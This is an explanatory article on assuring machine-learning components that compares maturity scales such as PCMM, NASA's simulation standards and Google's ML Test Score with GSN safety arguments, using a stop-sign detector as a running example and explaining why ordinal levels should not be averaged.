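# Maturity scores and structured safety arguments for machine learning components

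## Two ways of judging a learned component

A learned component, such as a car's object detector or software that reads medical scans, is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Somebody has to approve such a component before it goes into service, and engineers have two established ways of preparing that decision. One is a maturity scale, a table that grades several aspects of a model's development or evidence on ordered levels. The other is a safety argument, a structure of claims, reasons and evidence that leads to the conclusion that something is acceptably safe in a stated context. The two methods developed in different industries and produce quite different documents for the approver.

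### A detector of stop signs

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of an automated car that has to obey traffic signs on UK roads. A camera captures a stream of frames. Ordinary software evens out the light and removes noise, and then the object detector, a neural network, draws a box around each object and labels it, for example as "car" or "stop sign". The labelled boxes go into a database that tracks where the objects are. A decision component reads the database and controls the brakes, accelerator and steering.

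Training starts from pairs (x, y), where x is a camera frame and y is the set of boxes and labels that people have drawn for it. A full-size high-definition frame contains more than six million numbers. An unknown function f is assumed to map each x to its correct y, and the training procedure adjusts another function, h, until it comes close to f on the examples. On the road, however, h has to perform well on frames outside the examples. Most of the difficulty in judging learned components arises because nobody can write f down, so nobody can check h against a detailed specification as they would check a conventional program.

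A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reports a sign that does not exist, the car may brake and the vehicle behind may run into it. A real sign can also be dangerous if the car responds to it in the wrong place. For example, a car could stop abruptly on the main carriageway of a motorway because of a sign meant only for exiting traffic.

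A safety requirement is a testable statement of what a system or component must do to keep a hazard under control. Paterson and colleagues set three for the detector:

- SR1: the detector correctly detects any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign exists within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability that the detector reports a stop sign on the planned route where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
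- SR3: the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The figures in SR1 come from reasoning about the whole car. Analysts first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide that by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles, which gives the tolerable probability of missing any single sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign, and the frame rate and the decision logic together determine how many of those frames the detector has to get right. The 80-metre distance depends on the car's top speed and its worst-case braking. Paterson and colleagues describe these steps but don't publish the calculations. As a rough check, a car that brakes steadily at 3 metres per second squared needs about 63 metres to stop from 70 km/h and about 129 metres from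 100 km/h, so 80 metres is sensible only for a car that keeps to moderate speeds.

Such requirements therefore hold only inside an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road type, speed and weather. For the detector, engineers would list rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and hidden or damaged signs, each with a range. It is hard to show that such a list is complete, and Paterson and colleagues treat this as a subject of ongoing research.

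Verification and validation each have more than one meaning. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) sets out the two main pairs of definitions. For software engineers, verification checks that a product meets its specified requirements, and validation shows that it does its job in its intended environment. For simulation engineers, verification checks that a program correctly implements and solves the equations its developers had in mind, and validation measures how closely the model matches the real world for its intended use. The same test can therefore go by either name. Running the detector on real road images to see whether SR1 holds is verification to a software engineer, but a simulation engineer would be inclined to call it validation because it compares a model with reality. Machine-learning developers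 also use the term "validation data" for examples they use while still building the model.

### What the approver receives

Suppose that a safety manager at the car's manufacturer must approve the detector. A maturity assessor would hand her a table. The model for it might be PCMM, the scale that Oberkampf and colleagues devised at Sandia National Laboratories for computer simulations, with levels from 0 to 3. Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, describe the result as a comparison of the level achieved with the level desired for the intended application, and they insist that a discussion of the supporting evidence go with it. With invented rows and grades, a table for the detector could look like this:

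| Aspect | Level reached | Level wanted | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2 | 3 | Outside review of image sources; few frames with heavy rain |
| Labelling | 3 | 3 | Trained staff; independent check of a random sample |
| Testing on new images | 2 | 2 | Test report from a separate team |
| Behaviour in bad weather | 1 | 3 | Informal trials in fog |

The manager can see at once where the work is weak and where to spend the next month's budget. She should not subtract the numbers, because the levels are ordered but the distances between them are undefined, and the step from 2 to 3 may be much larger than the step from 1 to 2. The grades also don't show whether the detector meets SR1. Oberkampf and colleagues state explicitly that PCMM assesses the maturity of a modelling effort, not whether the accuracy of its predictions or the performance of the engineered system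 satisfies any requirement.

A safety-case author would give her a structured argument. The author might argue that the detector satisfies its safety requirements on UK roads, within the stated ranges of weather and light, because it meets SR1, SR2 and SR3 in tests on images its developers never saw, and further tests show that it performs as well on the car's own computer. This argument assumes that the car's safety analysis arrived at the right requirements.

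Each of those statements is a claim, something true or false that the author commits to supporting. Evidence is what the claims ultimately rest on, such as test results, analyses and records of reviews. A safety case is the safety argument together with its evidence, presented for review. On a large project this is a lot of material, so the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) separates the safety case, which contains all the project's safety information, from a report that summarises its arguments.

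### Drawing an argument

Safety-case authors often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which researchers at the University of York originated in the early 1990s under the influence of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, maintains the definition in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN a claim is a goal, a reference to an item of evidence is a solution, and a strategy explains how a set of smaller goals supports a larger one. A small argument for the detector, with a top goal close to the one that Paterson and colleagues use, has these parts:

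- G1, goal: The object detector satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.
  - C1, context: Description of the operational design domain.
  - A1, assumption: The safety analysis of the car has identified the requirements that apply to the detector.
  - S1, strategy: Argument over each of the three requirements.
    - G2, goal: The detector meets SR1.
      - Sn1, solution: Results of tests for missed signs.
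    - G3, goal: The detector meets SR2.
      - Sn2, solution: Results of tests for false detections.
    - G4, goal: The detector meets SR3.

Goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and solutions are circles. Lines with solid arrowheads mean "supported by" and run from G1 through S1 to the three lower goals, and from G2 and G3 to their solutions. Lines with hollow arrowheads mean "in context of" and connect G1 to C1 and to A1, an oval marked with the letter A. A small hollow diamond on the lower edge of G4 shows that it has no evidence under it yet. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point, because a goal would then support itself.

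By drawing this, the author asserts that if G2, G3 and G4 are all true, then G1 is true. The context and the assumption apply to everything beneath G1. The author can also attach a justification, which explains why a goal or strategy is acceptable and applies only to that element. A1 deserves scrutiny because GSN defines an assumption as a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A reviewer who doubts A1, or who thinks the images behind Sn1 were too easy, can point to that element and ask for more support. This makes disputes easier to discuss, but SCSC warns that drawing an argument does not establish that it is true.

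An argument pattern is a good argument with its particulars replaced by blanks so that authors can reuse it. AMLAS, the University of York's six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component, includes a set of these patterns.

### Where the two approaches came from

Maturity scales began with software projects and space hardware. Work on the Capability Maturity Model started in 1987 to improve software quality, and its successor, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, grades an organisation's software development processes. NASA was already grading technologies by then. According to the agency's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level scale in 1974, the levels were formally defined in 1989, and NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s. The scale runs from level 1, where scientists have observed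 and reported the basic principles, to level 9, where the finished system has worked in real missions. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) presented the scale as a consistent way to compare the maturity of different types of technology.

Neither tool suited engineers who had to use computer simulation to predict how a nuclear weapon or a spacecraft would behave in conditions that nobody could test. They made their own scales, several of which Oberkampf and colleagues review. One ranks the validation of a simulation in six steps, from having no idea of its maturity to confidence that it is valid. Another consists of two "meters", for verification and validation, and places "blind trust in the result" near the bottom of the validation meter. NASA drafted an interim standard so that people making critical decisions, such as whether to launch a Space Shuttle, would know how credible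 the simulation results were. When Oberkampf and colleagues tried to use the earlier approaches, they found it unclear what a grade meant, especially whether it described the quality of the process or of the results. They designed PCMM, in 2007, to grade the quality of the process.

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces how British industries adopted safety cases, partly in response to accidents. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which required nuclear plants to have a licence and a safety case. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. On the railways, the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988 had already changed how the industry assessed risk, but privatisation also contributed,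 and regulations introduced safety cases in 1994 as the network was being split among many companies. In defence, the second issue of Defence Standard 00-56 made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment in 1996. The standard is still in use, and its eighth issue is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023).

These rules rest on the view that the operator who creates a risk should work out how to control it. Older safety law often prescribed the precaution, down to who had to inspect a power press after a tool change. Under a safety-case regime, the operator has to analyse the risk and show how to control it, and an independent regulator challenges the analysis and can forbid the activity (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). "Acceptably safe" has a fairly definite meaning in this tradition. The operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably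 practicable, that is, until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Carmakers and standards bodies adopted safety cases later, and UL 4600, a US standard for assessing the safety cases of autonomous products, followed in 2020.

### Seven ways to approve a bad detector

A manager with a good-looking table or a well-drawn argument can still approve a component she should have sent back. This can happen for any of seven reasons.

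1. A skipped engineering activity. The car's computer may need a lighter version of the trained model, which stores the network's weights at lower precision and can perform worse. If nobody repeats the tests on that version, the test report describes a different model from the one on the road.
2. A wrong or missing requirement. A detector can meet SR1 in full and be useless in a car that travels too fast to stop within 80 metres.
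3. Unrepresentative data. In the example of Paterson and colleagues the images come from Germany although the car will drive in the UK, and too few of them show heavy rain.
4. A component that passes while the system is unsafe. The car's database of objects has a finite capacity and has to merge or discard entries, so a sign that the detector found correctly could vanish before the decision component reads it.
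5. Conditions nobody foresaw. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision aid for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment brought to light hazardous conditions that the design-stage analysis had missed. In one of them the software classified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue on the map.
6. Sensitivity to small input changes. A little sensor noise or thin fog alters the pixels slightly, and a sign that the detector recognised a moment ago disappears from its output.
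7. A faulty assessment. The people who grade the evidence or review the argument can get it wrong. After the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, an official review in 2009 criticised both how the safety case had come about and how assessors had judged it, and it questioned whether the project team, the suppliers and the independent advisers had understood what "reasonably practicable" required of them.

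## How a maturity scale turns evidence into levels

PCMM is a good scale to take apart because its designers published the wording of every level and explained how to apply it. Oberkampf and colleagues wrote it for simulations that solve partial differential equations, which describe such things as the spread of heat through a metal part or the flow of air around a missile. An assessor grades six elements of the work:

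- Representation and geometric fidelity: how much of the real object the simplifications leave out.
- Physics and material model fidelity: how far the model rests on physical laws, and how much of it engineers had to tune to data.
- Code verification: whether weak algorithms, programming errors or poor software practice corrupt the results.
- Solution verification: whether numerical error in this particular calculation, or a slip by the person who ran it, corrupts the results.
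- Model validation: how carefully the team compared the results with experiments.
- Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis: how thoroughly the team identified what it doesn't know and traced the effect on the prediction.

### An assessment, step by step

The team first defines the application by stating which system it is modelling, in what environment, and which outputs matter to the decision. Evidence that is strong for one application can be irrelevant to another, so a simulation code has a PCMM grade only for a particular use.

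Oberkampf and colleagues want a person or team with detailed knowledge of each element to fill in its row, though they accept that a project manager may sometimes know enough to complete all six. The assessor is therefore usually an insider, and independence comes from the peer reviews that the higher levels require.

The assessor then compares the evidence with the description of each level. At level 0 the team relies on individual judgement and experience. At level 1 it has made some informal assessment of accuracy and completeness. Level 2 requires some formal assessment and detailed evidence, and level 3 requires formal assessment throughout, with independent groups reviewing essentially all of it. The PCMM report is inconsistent about level 2, because its summary requires some review by an external group while its detailed text requires only review by an internal group. An organisation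 that adopts the scale must therefore decide whether a team can reach level 2 without external review.

Each element has its own version of these levels. The one for model validation distinguishes separate-effects tests, which isolate one physical process, from integral-effects tests, in which several processes act together. In paraphrase it runs as follows:

| Level | What the team has done to validate the model |
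|---|---|
| 0 | Relied on judgement, with few or no comparisons against measurements from similar systems |
| 1 | Measured accuracy, but for outputs not directly relevant to the application, or against experiments with large or unknown errors |
| 2 | Measured accuracy for some key outputs in both types of test; knows the experimental error well for most separate-effects tests but poorly for integral ones; has had some peer review |
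| 3 | Measured accuracy for all important outputs, in conditions directly relevant to the application; knows the experimental error well in every test; has had independent peer review |

The requirements accumulate, so an element at level 3 must also satisfy everything at levels 1 and 2. A team moves from level 1 to level 2 by making a comparison that bears on the application, and from level 2 to level 3 mostly through completeness and independence. In early trials, teams commonly met some but not all of the requirements at a level, so Oberkampf and colleagues allow scores in tenths, such as 1.5 for a team that has met half the requirements for level 2. The decimal shows only the share of requirements met.

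A team also cannot score highly on validation or uncertainty until code verification and solution verification have reached minimum scores, because a simulation can match an experiment by accident when a numerical error cancels an error in the physics. Oberkampf and colleagues consider traceable documentation important as proof that evidence exists, but they give no credit for it when grading the quality of that evidence.

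Their worked example ends with the scores 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, in the order of the list above. The physics is the most mature part, and nobody has formally checked the numerical error or the uncertainty. If the team then runs several simulations with different weld strengths and finds that weak welds change the result a great deal, the last score rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are no more accurate than before, but the decision maker now knows something about how far off they might be. Oberkampf and colleagues include this example because users kept reading a rise in maturity as a rise in accuracy. Greater maturity often comes with greater accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

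Assessors should finish grading before anyone asks whether the levels are high enough. Oberkampf and colleagues expected some users to want a single scale that covered both questions, but they refused to combine them because an assessor who knows what score the project needs is less likely to be objective. For the same reason, assessors must record the actual state of the work in the table and not count anything "nearly" finished.

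Oberkampf and colleagues report that early assessors were often unfamiliar with many of the concepts and learned them by filling in the table, and that sharing the result started discussions that would not otherwise have happened. *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) describes PCMM as an expert elicitation tool, a structured way of collecting expert judgement, and says that Sandia had applied it mainly to physics-based simulations for nuclear weapons. Much of the experience with PCMM therefore comes from the laboratory that invented it, and from models quite unlike an object detector.

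### The rows that stop making sense

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) says that PCMM gives a quick view of a model's strengths and weaknesses but objects that it applies mainly to three-dimensional models. The objection is fair for the geometry row, although Oberkampf and colleagues had noted that other models, such as those of electrical circuits, need a different idea of representation. A stop-sign detector contains no geometry of the road or the sign, so an assessor would have nothing to compare with the shape of the real object.

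The physics row is more of a problem because it does assign the detector a level. Its level 0 includes any model that consists entirely of statistical fits to data, which describes a neural network trained only on labelled frames. The detector would therefore stay at 0 however many images the team collected and however well it performed.

Verification methods from simulation carry over only partly to machine learning. A simulation engineer can run a program on a problem with a known exact solution and refine the grid on which the program calculates. If the method is second-order, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to about a quarter. When the error falls at that rate, the engineer has good evidence that the program solves the equations correctly. A detector has no equation with a known solution, and its developers have no predicted rate of improvement to check against when they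 double the number of training images. They can still verify some of the code, because ordinary tests can find bugs in training software.

Validation and uncertainty quantification transfer best. Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, calls them "readily transferrable", but her example of an epidemic model in which a neural network corrects for what the standard equations miss shows that the transfer takes work. The correction may reduce the error in the form of the model, but the analyst then has to account for uncertainty in the network's weights, architecture and numerical behaviour, as well as in the original equations.

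### What Sandia put in their place

Sandia's researchers have been adapting PCMM for scientific machine learning, in which learned models replace, supplement or speed up scientific simulations. Oldfield (2023), in *Scientific ML for National Security*, put data representation ahead of geometry because learned models get their patterns from data. He also suggested reconsidering the word "verification" for models that don't start with equations. Acquesta keeps the principle of verification but merges its two rows into "code/solution evaluation", which she considers one of the hardest elements to define. Mathematicians have proved, roughly, that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Acquesta points out that this is not sufficient in practice, since training can get stuck at weights that are only locally the best.

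Sandia National Laboratories' undated summary *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* turns the six adapted elements into questions. Sandia wrote the questions for scientific models, so the right-hand column only illustrates how they might apply to the detector.

| Element | Sandia's question, in paraphrase | For the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Data representation | Do the data for training, testing and validation represent the population? | Do the frames cover UK roads, weather and damaged signs? |
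| Domain awareness | Which physical phenomena must the model preserve, and does it? | Does the box around a sign grow steadily as the car approaches? |
| Code correctness | Can the team assure the quality of the software? | Do automatic tests cover the training and image-processing code? |
| Solution explainability | Can the model's customers understand its solutions? | Can an engineer see which part of the frame led to "stop sign"? |
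| Validation | Do predictions agree with true data kept out of training? | Does the detector meet SR1 to SR3 on new frames? |
| Uncertainty quantification | Which sources of uncertainty can the team reduce, and which not? | Would more frames of heavy rain help, or is the sign simply invisible? |

The first question is the biggest change. An ordinary simulation needs data only to tune some parameters or check the result, but a learned model depends on data from the start, so Sandia wants proof that the data are credible before anyone looks at the rest. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes an earlier project that planned such a check for classifiers that sort measured signals from weapon components. The team planned to examine the statistical properties of the inputs and the measurement noise, and to find which input features best separate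 the classes. It would then split the output's uncertainty into a part caused by unavoidable noise and a part that a better model could remove. The second part would show where more measurements or computing time would be worth paying for, which matters when experiments are expensive.

Sandia reports that it has refined the framework on a broad set of prototypes, but the summary gives no results from them. The conference session *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* describes a team that applied similar ideas, using a PCMM-based framework to choose what to examine in a learned substitute for an airflow simulation. The team wrote a datasheet for the training data, carried over the uncertainty of both the original simulation and the substitute, and compared performance near the edges of the training data with performance further inside. That last comparison would suit the detector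 too, because a frame with unusually heavy rain lies near the edge of its training data.

### Levels for explanations

Sandia's proposal for explanations is the most developed part of the adaptation. An explanation here is an account of why a model gave a particular output, such as a map highlighting the pixels that most influenced the label "stop sign". Developers often offer such maps as a reason to trust the model, but an explanation only approximates what the model does, and can do so poorly. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes grading the explanations as well.

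At level 0 the team applies no explanation methods and doesn't have to justify choosing a network over a simpler model that people can read directly. At level 1 it applies some, partly justifies the choice, and has colleagues review the work informally. Level 2 requires a full justification, explanations of both single outputs and the whole model, and an assessment of how good those explanations are. People from elsewhere in the institution also review the work formally. At level 3 the justification is rigorous, the reviewers come from outside the institution, and nobody has to make any significant assumption that the model relies on scientifically reasonable relationships.

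For the detector, this last requirement would rule out a network that recognises stop signs partly by the junctions behind them. It may be hard to show that a network meets this requirement. Goode and colleagues list the lack of agreed standards for explanations and the small amount of work on assessing them among their challenges. In a 2025 poster, *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, Goode, Acquesta and colleagues still call the levels their "current state" and name new assessment methods as the next thing to develop. Until those methods exist, a level 3 for explanations would rest mainly on the reviewers' opinion.

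The wording deliberately leaves room for opinion. Goode and colleagues stress that a PCMM assessor asks whether the team has done something that meets a requirement and doesn't prescribe the method. This keeps the scale from going out of date every time a new technique appears, but the assessor must decide what counts as meeting a requirement.

### Recommendations without levels

Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) cover much of the same ground in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, but they offer sixteen recommendations instead of a scale and say explicitly that these are not a rigid checklist. Their lead author works at Sandia, so any disagreement over using a scale is within the same laboratory. They too find code and solution verification hard to transfer to learned models and want researchers to document their data. The work has since appeared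 in the journal *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*, according to GW Engineering's *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2026).

A researcher can follow a recommendation, adapt it, or explain why it doesn't apply to her model. This flexibility suits a field whose models range from substitutes for airflow simulations to corrections for epidemic equations. It also avoids giving a model a low grade just because a requirement makes no sense for it, as PCMM's physics row would do to the detector. But the sixteen recommendations have no levels, so a safety manager has no stated point at which the work is good enough for her purpose, and no simple way to compare this month's state with last month's.

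Engineers who write standards face the same choice. An abstract in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* reports that the VVUQ-70 subcommittee of ASME, an American engineering society, has begun building a credibility assessment framework for machine-learning models. The first difficulty it raises is making one framework that applies broadly but is still useful for an individual model.

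### The ML Test Score

Google's engineers approached the matter from another side. They had learned components in daily service, for example to predict which advertisements people would click on, and they wanted to know whether each was fit to run in production. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) is probably the best-known rubric of this type. It has 28 tests in four groups of seven:

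- Data tests check, among other things, that input values stay within expected ranges and that the code preparing the inputs has tests of its own.
- Model tests include a comparison with a simpler model and a check of quality on important subsets, so that a good overall average can't hide a failure in one country.
- Infrastructure tests cover the machinery around the model. Can the team repeat the training, try a new model on a small share of traffic first, and go back quickly to the old one?
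- Monitoring tests look for trouble after launch, such as inputs that drift, a model that has grown old, or predictions that get worse.

On the ML Test Score, a team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting and distributing the results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Every test has the same weight, and the final score is the lowest of the four group scores. A team raises its PCMM level by producing better evidence and having others review it, whereas it raises its ML Test Score by making tests routine. Breck and colleagues expect the team to fix whatever a test finds, but the team earns the points even if it doesn't.

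Interviewers used the rubric with 36 teams at Google. No single test was in place at more than 80% of the teams, but for most tests, at least half of the teams earned some credit. One team discovered a completely untested thousand-line file that created its model's inputs. Another realised that it couldn't detect poor predictions confined to a single country. A team working on speech was sure its system couldn't be biased because it dealt only with sound waves, until the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

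The interviews also showed why teams skip useful tests. Several teams assumed that a larger system upstream would catch errors in their data, or that one downstream would detect their failures. Many tried new models on a small share of traffic, but usually because their release software made it easy. One team without such software found its only attempt so painful that it vowed never to repeat it. Among the rarest tests was the one that Breck and colleagues consider perhaps the most important, which checks that the model's inputs are computed the same way in service as in training. The stop-sign detector could easily be affected by such a mismatch. If the car's software evens out the light slightly differently from the software that prepared the training frames, the network receives images on the road unlike any it was trained on.

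Other findings show limits to the rubric's usefulness for such a detector. Teams that worked only with images or audio felt that many of the data tests didn't apply to them. Breck and colleagues reply that people should still inspect the raw data, which can reveal problems such as suspiciously similar backgrounds whenever the target is present. Teams with scarce or expensive labels also struggled with several tests because they couldn't easily measure model quality. The score bands matched other impressions of the systems inside Google, but Breck and colleagues report no comparison between a team's score and its later failures. Their interviews show that the rubric helps teams find gaps, but not how much safer or more reliable a system becomes when its score goes up.

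### A profile of the detector

PCMM has no row for what happens after release, which a quarter of the tests in the ML Test Score cover. A sensible scale for the detector would borrow from both and take its data row from Sandia. The illustrative levels below follow PCMM's general pattern and extend the invented table that the safety manager received earlier.

| Element | Illustrative level | Reason for the level | What the next level would take |
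|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 | The team counted frames for each condition in the operational design domain, and outsiders reviewed the sources; the roads are German and heavy rain is scarce | Enough UK frames in every important condition, with independent review |
| Model testing | 2 | A separate team measured SR1 to SR3 on new images; trials in fog were informal | Measured results for all important conditions, on the car's own computer, with independent review |
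| Uncertainty | 1 | The test report gives a margin of error but lumps all its causes together | Separate estimates for chance variation and for gaps in the data |
| Deployment monitoring | 0 | A plan exists, but nothing is running | Working checks on camera input and missed signs, with an informal review |

The level for data reflects how well the team knows and has reviewed its data, so it may look generous for a detector trained on the wrong country's roads. The table includes the shortfall because someone counted the images. A team with the same images and no counts would be at level 0.

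For the uncertainty row, suppose the detector finds the sign in 960 of 1,000 test frames. Reporting only "96%" would be level 0, because it presents the result as exact. If the frames were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 94.8% to 97.2%, and its lower end is below the 95% that SR1 requires. Reporting that interval takes the team to level 1. But many frames show the same sign in the same light, so they are not independent and the true margin is wider. The interval also does not cover the team's ignorance about heavy rain, which more frames of dry German roads would not reduce. To reach level 2, the team would have to estimate that ignorance separately from the chance variation between frames.

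Monitoring gets a 0 because PCMM's rule about unfinished work also applies here, even though the engineers have written a careful plan. The manager could raise the level before the first sale by switching on the checks in the test cars.

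## Combining several levels into one rating

The detector's profile has four levels: 2 for data, 2 for model testing, 1 for uncertainty and 0 for monitoring. The safety manager has a single decision to make, and a colleague will eventually ask her for an overall rating. She could give the mean, 1.25, or the lowest level, 0. These ratings would give quite different impressions of the detector, although both come from the same assessment.

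### What ordered levels allow

A maturity scale is an ordinal scale because its levels are ordered but the distances between them are undefined. Any other labels in the same order are equally valid, so an assessor may replace every label x with g(x), where g is any strictly increasing function. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grades simulations from 0 to 4, lets a project change the labels to suit its customers. If relabeling changes a conclusion, that conclusion depends on the choice of labels and is not supported by the assessment.

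Suppose that two suppliers offer detectors, and that assessors grade both on data, testing, uncertainty and monitoring, in that order:

| Model | Levels | Lowest level | Mean with labels 0, 1, 2, 3 | Mean with labels 0, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A has the higher mean with the usual labels, but B has the higher mean with the second set, which keeps the levels in the same order. If the labels are 0, a, b and c, A's total is 3c and B's is 4b. A therefore has the higher mean only if the difference between b and c is more than a third of the difference between 0 and b. The assessment doesn't show whether this is true.

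If one model is at least as high as the other on every element and higher on at least one, it has the higher mean however anyone spaces the labels, but the manager can see that its profile is better without calculating anything. In every other case, somebody can reverse the result by widening the steps between levels on an element where the losing model is ahead. NASA accepted this in a note to the 2016 revision of its standard, describing the levels as "ordinal only" and telling assessors not to do arithmetic with them.

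### Means and weighted sums

Averaging the levels assumes that all steps are equal and that strength in one element makes up for weakness in another. The second assumption would be doubtful even if someone had measured the steps. Model A has excellent data and testing, but nobody would notice if its camera input changed after launch, and better training data would not help with that. PCMM prevents one such trade-off by requiring a minimum level of verification before a team can score highly on validation.

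A weighted sum lets the manager count some elements more than others. If she gives data a weight of 0.4, testing 0.3, uncertainty 0.2 and monitoring 0.1, the detector scores 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.6. Raising monitoring from 0 to 3 would add 0.3, while raising data by a single level would add 0.4. Her weights therefore favor one more level of data over a complete monitoring system, even if she meant only that data is more important. The weights determine how much a step in one element counts relative to a step in another, so she can't set them sensibly without knowing what the steps are worth.

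Records of past failures could supply the rates if they showed how much each level had reduced failures in similar components, but such records are rare. *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models* (Alshareef et al., 2025) cites a review of 409 articles on maturity models, of which only 12 (3%) dealt with validation.

NASA's engineers tried weighting scores before they stopped using arithmetic to combine them. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, describes the first permanent version of the standard, from 2008, which had eight factors. Early drafts took a weighted average of all eight. The final text dropped that average but kept weights within five of the factors, each of which combined a score for evidence with a score for technical review. The review could have a weight of at most 0.3. At that weight, a factor with insufficient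 evidence (0) and a perfect review (4) would get 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the review alone could lift it above level 1.

### The lowest level

During its final review, NASA's Engineering Management Board changed the overall score from a weighted average to the minimum of the eight factors. Babula and colleagues explain that "a chain is only as strong as its weakest link". Under this rule, A scores 0 and B scores 2, and the result is the same if the manager relabels all the elements as 0, 3, 4, 5.

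Taking the minimum still assumes that a level means the same in every row. If only the monitoring levels were relabelled, as 3, 4, 5 and 6, A would have 3, 3, 3, 3 and B would have 2, 2, 2, 5, so A would have the higher minimum. To rule out this relabelling, someone would have to show that level 0 for monitoring is worse than level 2 for data. A scale can make such comparisons more plausible by using similar wording in each row, as PCMM does with its progression from personal judgement to independent review, but equally informal work on two elements need not be equally dangerous. In the 2016 revision, NASA advised against comparing levels between factors, except at the two ends of the scale. A 0 always means that there is too little evidence to claim anything higher, and a 4 is always the best possible grade. The manager can therefore treat any 0 as a warning, but she has less reason to think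 that a 1 in one row is worse than a 2 in another.

Babula and colleagues tried the 2008 rule on a model of the James Webb Space Telescope, which predicts how the structure's vibrations would affect its images. They graded the model in 2008 as it should stand just before launch, assuming that all planned tests and reviews went well:

| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Verification | 1.3 |
| Validation | 3.0 |
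| Input pedigree (where the input data came from) | 3.0 |
| Results uncertainty | 2.3 |
| Results robustness (how well the team knows the sensitivities) | 2.3 |
| Use history | 4.0 |
| Management of the modelling work | 3.0 |
| People's qualifications | 4.0 |

The mean is 2.9, but the overall score is 1.3, the score for verification. Verification scored low because the model runs on a commercial program and the team had not asked the vendor for its software test records. The same program earned a 4 for use history because space engineers have relied on it for many missions. If the vendor had sent records good enough for level 2, verification and the overall score would both have risen to 2.0, with no change to the model. The vendor might also have refused, to protect its trade secrets. An approver who sees only "1.3" can't tell whether the model has a known fault or the team never requested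 the records. Babula and colleagues attribute the low score to an outlier and call the average "actually a very good score", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of the weakest link.

The minimum also hides progress. If the detector's team spent six months raising its data level from 2 to 3, the overall score would still be 0 because monitoring is at 0. A detector with 0 in every row would have the same score.

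The ML Test Score combines the two methods by adding points within each of four groups and taking the lowest total. Adding these points is easier to defend than adding PCMM levels, because each point means one more test that runs automatically. A team with totals of 6, 6, 6 and 1 gets a 1, so it can't make up for poor monitoring with more data tests. Within a group, however, all tests count equally, so a team loses no more by skipping the most important test than the least important.

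The level for a single element is also something like a minimum. NASA requires a model to meet every condition of a level and gives no partial credit, whereas PCMM allows scores in tenths. Blattnig, Green and colleagues apply a similar rule in *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, using a scale they developed at NASA's Langley Research Center. They report that a statistical study of hurricane tracks got level 1 of 4 for validation because the analyst had assumed that the recorded tracks contained no error, although the analyst believed the rest of the validation deserved a 4. Because every level in a profile is already a summary, the written evidence has to go with it.

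### A required level for each element

The manager can avoid combining the levels if she decides in advance what level each element needs and then checks the elements one by one. Each row can use any set of labels, as long as the required level and the actual level in that row use the same set.

Blattnig and colleagues build their scale around this comparison. They select only categories with "show-stopping characteristics", where good results elsewhere can't make up for a bad one. In their chart, a bar shows the level achieved and a thick line shows the level required. The bar is green if it reaches the line, yellow if it falls one level short and red if it falls further short. The colours still have the earlier problem to a small extent, because they treat one missing level of validation as equal to one missing level of staff training.

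Their example of a radiation analysis for a Moon or Mars mission shows how requirements can differ from row to row. They ask for level 3 in validation because most measurements from space come from low Earth orbit, where the radiation is significantly different. They ask for only level 2 in the operators' qualifications because a website automates most of the calculation and catches some errors. They also ask for level 2 in uncertainty because the vehicle's design rules already called for a single calculated figure without a range, which is a weaker reason.

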